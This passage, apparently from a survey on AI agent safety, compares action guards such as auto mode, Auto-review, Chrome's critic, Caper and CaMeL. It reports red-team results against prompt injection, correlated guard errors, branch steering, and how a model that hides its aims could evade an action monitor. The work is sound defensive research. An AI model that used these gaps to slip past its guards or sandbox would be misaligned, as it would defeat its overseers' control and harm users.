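The main drawback of hiding tool outputs is that the guard may lack evidence of how the agent chose a target. Suppose the user asks the agent to cancel "my job" on a shared computing cluster, and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123. The action is probably fine if the agent found that ID in a list of the user's jobs, but if it guessed, it may cancel somebody else's work. The guard receives the same command either way. Anthropic accepts this drawback in exchange for better protection against injections.

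A shell command can refer to a folder through a variable, a name that stands for a stored value. If the value came only from the output of another command, the guard can't determine what a deletion would remove. Since version 2.1.205, the guard has blocked forced deletions of whole folders when nothing it is shown assigns the variable. The user can clear the block by naming the folder, or the agent can retry the command with the full path written out.

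When the path is written out, the guard can see what the agent will delete, which is often sufficient. But the guard can't determine from the path alone whether the agent picked the right folder. Auto-review typically also sees relevant tool outputs, so it can check whether the path appeared in a list of temporary folders or in a stranger's email.

### What a command will do

Even a guard with the full conversation may not know what a command will do, because the command can run code stored elsewhere. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to remove temporary build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs instructions from a file in the project. Those instructions delete temporary files in one project but delete the source code and its history in another.

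The paper measures this gap with 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a harmless version. Both versions had the same request and command, but the dangerous one ran a tool that also deleted or overwrote a file the user wanted to keep. The paper also introduces a guard called Caper, which takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, then runs the command in the workspace with the network off. Caper gives a language model a short report of what changed, which protected files the command read, and what connections it attempted. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot.

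| Guard | Harmful commands blocked | Harmless twins blocked | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% | 62.7% |
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 14.7% | 15.7% | 62.7% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 62.7% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Caper with a simpler agent program | 84.3% | 1.0% | 7.8% |

Auto mode blocked harmful commands and their twins equally often, as expected when a guard is shown the same information in both cases. When Caper replaced auto mode's guard in Claude Code, with the same agent and the same model making the decisions, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm fell by almost 56 percentage points.

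The full conversation helped Caper's language model less than a report of the command's effects did. With only the command, the model let 44.1% of the dangerous tasks end in harm and blocked 52.0% of the twins. With the full conversation, harm fell to 17.6% but the model blocked 61.8% of the twins, so it had mostly become more cautious. With the command and the report of its effects, harm fell to 1.0% and the model blocked none of the twins.

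Reading the code in advance helped only partly. In another version, a model followed the command to the files it used and predicted what would happen. Harm then occurred in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the guard still blocked 61.8% of the twins, including every one that used a compiled program, which the model couldn't read. This suggests a limit on what read-only checks like Auto-review's could achieve. The researchers didn't test Auto-review itself because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside the workspace, where Codex doesn't call its guard by default.

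All the decisive evidence in these tasks is inside the tool, which is the best case for Caper. On SABER, a broader set of tasks with harms such as leaked passwords, replacing auto mode's guard with Caper reduced the harm rate from 14.8% to 10.0%, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Wu and colleagues also ran auto mode with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the guard instead of Anthropic's model, so the results are better evidence about what auto mode shows its guard than about the product's error rates.

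Running a command first has its own risks. Restoring a snapshot can't recall a message that has already left the computer, so Caper turns off the network. A malicious tool could also detect the test and do nothing harmful until it's over.

### Adding facts about the environment

Anthropic fills some of these gaps by giving the reviewer a few specific facts while still withholding the tool outputs. For example, a command that publishes code often names its destination only by a nickname, which doesn't reveal whether the destination is public. Claude Code now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because code that is routinely published to the team's private repository may be a leak if it goes to a public one.

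Claude Code also checks for unsaved work before commands such as `git reset --hard`, and tells the guard whether there is any. That command returns a project to its last saved version, so it destroys any unsaved edits but does no damage if there are none.

Facts like these are useful because they are short and come from software that Anthropic controls. If a web page falsely claims that a repository is private, the guard doesn't have to rely on that page or on the agent's account of it.

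Anthropic added the extra facts in response to a two-week test by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions and shared some that the guard had missed. Anthropic's changes mainly gave the guard more context, including whether a repository was public or private, the state of unsaved work and explicit rules for handling data. The guard's miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

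Anthropic had used some of these attacks to improve the guard, which could make the result look better than it is. But Apollo also tested the guard on attacks it had never shared. The new version caught about half of the ones the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of the ones the old version had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of these attacks, the new one would miss about 7.8% (0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88%), so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the shared attacks.

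The test doesn't show how much each fact contributed, because Anthropic changed the facts and the rules together. Anthropic also published no false positive rate for the improved guard, so some of the gain may have come from flagging more actions overall. It warns that the 7% applies to deliberate attacks and isn't an estimate for real use.

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes deciding what a monitor is shown as a trade-off. A monitor needs enough context to decide, but more text increases cost, delay and the risk of prompt injection, and can make the monitor less accurate. The publication doesn't recommend a single best view.

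Anthropic lets organizations list the repositories, storage locations and web domains they trust, so that the guard stops blocking routine internal work. A company's software can also attach notes to tool outputs. The guard reads the notes but not the outputs, so the company can tell it, for example, that a deleted database was only a test copy. The quality of the verdict then depends on whoever writes the notes, and a note that copied text from a web page would expose the guard to content that Anthropic had hidden from it.

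The guard also needs information about timing. It trusts remote repositories that were part of the project when the session began, but not those the agent adds later. Before version 2.1.200, it trusted both, so an agent could have added a new remote repository and then sent code there as if the user had chosen it.

### Comparing the guard with people

Anthropic also compared auto mode with the human approval it replaces. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Only six testers refused a command that auto mode would have allowed. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

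The study shows that approving commands out of habit provides little protection. But it may overstate how careless people are with their own work, because the testers used an artificial environment where an approved command couldn't harm anything of theirs.

Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A language model graded the harm. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

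When Anthropic published its first results for auto mode, the guard ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, so the 17% miss rate describes an older version. Many more people also depend on auto mode now. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reported in November that interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan.

### Auto-review's results and limits

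Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review in April 2026 on several kinds of synthetic cases.

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% |
| Injections that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| All injections, including deletions and tampering with data | 90.2% |
| Hard cases from MonitoringBench, a test for monitors | 96.1% |

The 99.3% figure excludes two kinds of attack, and including them lowers it by nine points. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the guard mostly allowed the extra cases because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. On MonitoringBench, the guard got credit if it would have rejected any action in a trace, which is easier than stopping the action that does the harm.

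In a sample of real requests that users had approved, the guard approved 99.1%. If the users were right to approve them, its false positive rate was about 0.9% on actions that needed review. Over all actions, including the many that stayed in the sandbox, it blocked 0.07%. Neither figure is directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, because the two products send different actions to their guards.

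The recall figures aren't comparable either. Auto-review's 90.3% on overeager actions is higher than the 83% implied by auto mode's first results, but OpenAI tested on synthetic cases and Anthropic on real ones. The guards also ran on different models. Trębacz and colleagues didn't test Auto-review with tool outputs and the agent's messages hidden, so their results can't show whether seeing them helped.

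OpenAI reports that people and automated systems that attacked the guard found ways to mislead it into approving commands the user hadn't authorized. The guard never checks actions inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues add that it offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. To catch such a model, they recommend other monitoring, including of its reasoning.

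In discussing auto mode, Anthropic similarly says that a guard on actions can catch a model that hides its intentions but does something clearly forbidden, while a monitor of the model's reasoning can catch harmful intentions behind actions that look innocent. A developer can withhold the reasoning from one guard and still give it to another.

Auto-review also lets users tell the guard that they consent to a blocked action. The user can approve that exact action for one retry, and the guard reviews it again with the approval in its context. The guard can still refuse if its policy doesn't allow users to override that kind of block. This approval is more precise than a vague earlier request because the user knows which command they are approving.

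The figures may no longer describe the current guard. It ran on GPT-5.4 in April, but OpenAI planned to remove that model from Codex at the end of August for users who sign in with ChatGPT, according to its release notes (2026). Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at both detecting risk and recognizing what the user wanted, so a newer model might do better with the same information.

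### Chrome's critic

Chrome's critic is shown the least of the three reviewers. It runs after the Gemini agent has planned an action and can veto that action. After a veto, the agent receives feedback and makes a new plan, or returns control to the user after repeated failures. A variant of the critic also checks whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent opens it.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a museum ticket for Friday. The critic could easily reject an attempt to transfer money to a stranger. But if the agent selects a Saturday ticket and the date appears only in the page's text, the critic may be unable to notice the error. That depends on what the metadata includes, which Parker doesn't specify. Chrome also tries to get the user's confirmation before a purchase, and the user can see the date.

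The argument for showing the critic only metadata is plausible, but there appears to be no public evidence of how many harmful actions it misses or how many harmless ones it blocks. Parker describes automated attacks that Google uses to measure each change to Chrome's defences, but gives no results. In a later description by Google Cloud, the critic still judges only metadata.

### Zero successful attacks against 5.83%

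Only one of these evaluations is a published test that directly compares auto mode with Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned it from Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company. The testers ran 72 scenarios with indirect injections ten times each. A successful attack would have caused serious harm outside the test, such as fraud or the theft of private data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

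The testers also ran the agents without either guard.

| Agent | No guard | With its guard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Most of the difference existed before any guard ran. The Claude models almost never obeyed the planted instructions, so auto mode had almost nothing to stop. Auto-review had many more attacks to stop, and successful attacks fell by about 69% when it was on. This doesn't show that Auto-review is the better guard, because nobody tested auto mode on an agent that obeyed planted instructions as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did.

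The test also can't isolate the effect of what each guard is shown. Auto mode includes the separate scan of tool outputs, so its result doesn't measure the action guard alone. The guards run on different models and check different actions. If an attack on Codex succeeded through an action that didn't need approval, Auto-review couldn't have stopped it, however much of the trace it could read. A test that isolated this effect would keep the agent, the guard's model and the actions it checks the same, and change only the text the guard receives. It would also need attacks designed for each version of that text, because giving a guard more text gives an attacker more ways to influence it.

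Several other conditions limit the result. The testers gave both agents the same simple browser tools, without the safeguards in each company's own browser extension. They developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning setting and the Claude models at a high one. They used the versions available on July 17, 2026, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

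If the attempts were independent, zero successes in 720 would still be consistent with a success rate of up to about 0.4% at the 95% confidence level. The attempts repeat only 72 scenarios, so they provide less information than 720 different attacks would.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, asked for more independent confirmation. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to run a second package before testing the code. If the second package steals data, the command that starts it can still look like an ordinary part of the user's task. As in the Caper experiment, the harm is in code that the guard hasn't read. Later that month, Willison (2026) described an outside researcher's attack in which auto mode allowed malware to start and, in a few runs, blocked Claude's attempt to stop it.

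## Designs that depend less on what one guard sees

In Willison's example, the harm is in a software package that the guard never reads, so showing the guard more of the conversation wouldn't help. Developers can rely less on what any one guard sees by combining guards that see different things, or by building the agent so that a guard's mistake does limited damage.

### The arithmetic of combined guards

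Suppose two guards each miss 10% of attacks, and the system blocks an action if either guard flags it. An attack succeeds only if both guards miss it, which happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) if their errors are independent. If both guards miss exactly the same attacks, the rate stays at 10% and the second guard adds no protection.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula that also covers the cases in between:

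P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the guards' errors. If each guard misses 10% of attacks, the share that both miss is 1% + 9% × ρ, so 4.6% of attacks get through when ρ is 0.4.

When either of two guards can block an action, differences between them help catch more harmful actions but also cause more false alarms. Two guards that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless actions will together flag 2% if they make the same mistakes, but almost 4% if their mistakes are independent. In a two-stage cascade, which blocks only what both classifiers flag, differences between the classifiers reduce false alarms but let more harmful actions through.

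### Why guards fail on the same attacks

A shared information gap is the clearest cause. If neither guard's input shows whether the user asked for the payroll file, adding a third guard with the same input won't help.

Guards can also share weaknesses in how they judge what they do see. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gave several guards the text of 560 agent actions that they should have blocked. Two Claude models each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%, which implies a correlation of about 0.43.

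A set of 174 text-matching rules combined much better with a language model. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the Claude models missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4% of the actions, and the measured rate was 1.3%.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent guards:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

where *g* is the geometric mean of the guards' separate miss rates. The two Claude models were worth 1.3 independent guards, while the rules and one model were worth about two. Using models from different companies helped little. Pairs that included a DeepSeek model were worth 1.3 to 1.4 guards, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 for pairs of Claude models.

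An independent guard can still be weak. The rules missed 53% of a separate set of cloud-computing actions that they weren't written for. Adding rules for that area cut the overall miss rate by about a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three language models had let through. Yang also didn't test attackers who adapt, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

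Sharing a base model seems to increase the overlap. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two versions of a Qwen model that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. But different models still share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes their votes worth about

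9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. Both studies concern general judging tasks, so the exact figures may not apply to guards.

Some attacks are hard for every guard to recognize. Yang estimates that this explains between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses among the language models, depending on the measure of difficulty.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a larger combination of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Without safeguards, 74% of attacks succeeded. One guard model alone reduced this to 3%, and all seven safeguards together reduced it to 2%. With only the other six, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with the 47% predicted from their separate results.

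The full combination also refused 83% of harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, compared with 8% for the unprotected model. When the researchers tested each safeguard separately, 60% of these prompts were refused by at least one. Some safeguards changed the model's instructions or input, so together they caused refusals that none had caused alone.

Guards that receive different information, such as Anthropic's probe and text classifier or the two layers of auto mode, are more likely to make different mistakes.

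Even then, some attacks can fool both guards. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice, and someone has changed the account number on it. The invoice contains no suspicious instruction, and the payment is what the user asked for, so each guard's view looks normal. Neither guard has the correct account number to check against.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, limits what an attack can do without needing to detect it. Pramod and colleagues therefore class CaMeL as a change to the agent rather than a way of monitoring it. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how CaMeL extends a two-model design he proposed in 2023.

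Take the request to look up the museum's Friday opening time and email it to Ana. One model, the planner, receives the user's messages and descriptions of the tools, but never any tool outputs. It writes a program in a restricted version of the Python language, which might look like this:

```
page = search_web("museum Friday opening time")
time = ask_reader("Find the Friday opening time", page)
send_email(to=ana_address, body=time)
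```

The user supplied Ana's address earlier in the conversation. A second model, the reader, receives the web page and extracts the opening time. It has no tools, so if it obeys the planted instruction, it can't open the payroll file or send an email, and can at worst return a false value.

CaMeL's software then runs the program and records where each value came from. The page came from the web, as did the time the reader extracted from it, and the address came from the user. Before each tool call, the software checks these records against a policy. The policy might allow an email if the recipient's address came from the user or a list of known contacts, and otherwise require the user's approval. The records can also list who may read a value, so a policy can stop private data from going to anyone else.

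The payroll attack fails even if no guard notices the planted instruction, because the program has no step that opens the payroll file and nothing on the page can add one.

The record of sources matters when untrusted text supplies part of an action. Suppose the user asks the agent to email a document to the contact address on the museum's page. An attacker who can edit the page can replace the address without adding a step to the program. Willison's original design had a planner and a reader but no record of sources, so it would have sent the document to the attacker. CaMeL's policy can stop the email because the address came from the web.

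### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Willison quotes CaMeL's designers as writing that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the test environment with planted instructions. A later paper, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), supports much of this claim. It compared ten defences on five models, using attacks that adapted to each defence. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed harmless tasks on four of the five models.

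Filters that look for planted text did much worse against adapted attacks. One, PIGuard, stopped all of AgentDojo's standard attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the adapted ones succeeded. Ma and colleagues report that ROPE, a defence that also tracks where values came from, reduced the share of tasks completed by at most 7 percentage points in their main tests. Some of them designed ROPE, so an outside comparison would be useful.

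Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, who include one of CaMeL's designers, tested groups of agents that delegate work to one another (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). On a version of AgentDojo adapted for such groups, CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate across five models from 12.9% to 0.2%. GPT-5.5 resisted all the attacks even without CaMeL. The researchers caution that stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition.

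In a second benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the planner had to write the whole program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when a search returns something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for that result.

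This is an even bigger problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner wrote programs with many alternative branches, which averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks. The system kept up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counted as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%.

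The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. FIDES, a similar design that calls the planner again before each step, used 29.6 times as many. Calling the planner once uses far fewer tokens, but it requires the planner to anticipate more.

### Where CaMeL's guarantee ends

CaMeL fixes the possible steps in advance, but untrusted data can still influence which of them the agent takes. If a program buys a ticket only when the museum is open, a false opening time can determine whether the agent buys one. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They showed that misleading screen content could make an agent take the wrong branch, and that cross-checks by other models didn't reliably prevent it.

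Source tracking can limit the damage from false data, but only if its policies are strict enough. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), such attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence, 25.0% with CaMeL's two models alone, 23.1% with its normal tracking and 0% with its strictest tracking.

Even strict policies can't verify the opening time on the museum's website. CaMeL also doesn't block harmful requests from the user, because the planner treats the user's request as trusted.

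CaMeL also works poorly for requests whose steps come from outside text, such as "do everything on the to-do list at this address". The planner can't write the program without reading the list, but if it does, anyone who can edit the list can choose the agent's actions.

Someone also has to write and maintain the policies. If a policy is cautious, users must approve many actions, which may bring back the habitual approval that auto mode is meant to replace.

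Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents delegate work. If the museum agent copies text from the web page into its instructions for an email agent, the second agent's planner treats that text as a trusted request. All the successful attacks on CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark worked this way. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions separately from outside data and using software to reject any instruction that contains tool output. After this change, none of the 949 attempts per model succeeded. The change lowered task completion on the industrial tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

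Peters-Gill and colleagues also discuss two criticisms by researchers who study information flow in agents. The first is that CaMeL can miss indirect influence. For example, a program might set a value to "open" and change it to "closed" only if a web page announces a closure. If the value stays "open", CaMeL may record it as trusted, even though it depended on the page. The second is that when CaMeL retries a failed program, the pattern of failures can reveal private information. The version for groups of agents doesn't retry, but it can still miss indirect influence.

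### Limits on websites and files

Chrome's Agent Origin Sets limit which origins (roughly, websites) an agent can use for a task. Parker describes two sets: read-only origins, whose pages the agent may read, and read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. Chrome can withhold content from any other origin, including advertisements embedded in an allowed page.

A new origin has to pass the relevance check by a variant of the User Alignment Critic, which doesn't receive web content. Chrome also requires any web address the model generates to be a known public one, because an invented address could contain private data. Chrome first released a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set.

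Suppose the user asks only for the museum's opening time. The agent may follow an instruction planted on the museum's page and try to open the user's bank account, but Chrome should refuse because the bank isn't relevant to the task. The limit helps less if the user also asks the agent to email Ana. The museum's page and the user's email account are then both relevant, so the agent can read the planted instruction on the page and act on it in the email account.

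Origin sets also depend on a model to decide what is relevant. Chrome can enforce the sets in code, but if the check wrongly admits an attacker's site, the code will enforce the wrong limit, so other protections are still needed. A classifier checks each page for planted instructions, and Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits sites on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. Berschadski (2026) reports in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome also requires a person's approval before high-stakes actions such as financial transactions.

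An operating-system sandbox applies similar limits to programs. If a coding agent's sandbox lets it write only to the project folder and blocks the network, the operating system will stop any command from changing another folder or uploading a file. This holds whether the command came from the user or a web page, and whether or not the agent understood what it would do. *Out-of-Band Prompt Injection Defences* (2026), a blog post about Codex, presents the Codex sandbox as an example of security that doesn't depend on the model.

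A sandbox can reduce the need to know what a command will do, but only for effects outside the sandbox. It doesn't stop a command from deleting the user's work inside the project folder, where most of the harm in the Caper tests occurred. A tighter sandbox would prevent more damage but would also block more legitimate work, such as downloading a package or publishing code.

Developers let agents ask to leave the sandbox, so the design again relies on a guard, such as Auto-review, to judge those requests. The sandbox limits the damage if the guard never runs, but not if the guard wrongly approves a request.

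### Telling a guard where text came from

A provenance label records where a piece of text or a value came from. It can fill a specific information gap without showing the guard the text itself. When the agent proposed to cancel job abc123, a label naming the command that returned the ID would have shown the guard that the agent hadn't guessed it.

Such labels are useful only if an attacker can't write them. In the design from *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), the application assigns them when it fetches the text. An attacker may control everything on a web page, including a sentence claiming to come from the user, but the application still labels all of it as web content.

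*Agent-Sentry* (2026) labels each argument of a tool call. For the payroll email, the record could show that the outside address came from the museum's page. Agent-Sentry treats any value whose source it can't find as hostile. It also counts how many untrusted sources in a row contributed to a value, because a planted instruction may pass through several documents before the agent acts on it.

Labels are harder to keep accurate when a language model rewrites the text. CaMeL's program passes values from one step to the next, so its software can follow most of them directly. An ordinary agent writes each tool call after reading the whole conversation, and any earlier passage may have influenced it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) used 400 scenarios to test a tool that reconstructs these influences. The tool found 93.5% of them, and 92.1% of those it reported were real. It examines finished runs,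 so it can help investigators but can't block an action.

A source label also doesn't guarantee that the text came from that source or that it is safe to follow. If a user pastes a web page into the chat, the application may label the text as the user's own. A company document may be a trusted source and still contain an instruction that an outsider added. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains that a policy can consider a value's content and intended use along with its source. A web page may be a good source for an opening time but a bad one for the address to which an agent sends a payroll file.

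### What still depends on judgment

The designs protect against different gaps and restrict users in different ways.

| Design | Gap it makes less harmful | What users may lose | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards with different views | A fact that only one guard has | Harmless actions that either guard flags | Every verdict |
| CaMeL | A planted instruction that nobody noticed | Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads | Whether extracted values are true, and which exceptions to approve |
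| Agent Origin Sets | A planted instruction to use an unrelated site | Tasks that lead to unexpected sites | Which sites are relevant, and what to do on them |
| Sandbox | A command's unknown effects outside its limits | Work that needs other files or the network | Actions inside the sandbox, and requests to leave it |
| Provenance labels | The unknown source of a value | Actions that use values from unknown sources, if the policy blocks them | Whether the source is suitable for the action |

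Fixed limits work best when a developer can define a forbidden action without knowing what the user intended. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested such limits in a business application with 25 scenarios. Code that enforced users' permissions and kept workspaces separate stopped every violation aimed at those limits, whatever the model proposed. The full system completed 23 tasks without an unsafe action, compared with 17 completed tasks when the researchers turned off some of its protections.

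With those protections off, however, the agent changed the wrong record in two cases. The application's own checks allowed it because the user had permission to change that record and the request was correctly formatted. Only the protections that asked the user to choose between similar records or confirm the change could have caught the mistake.
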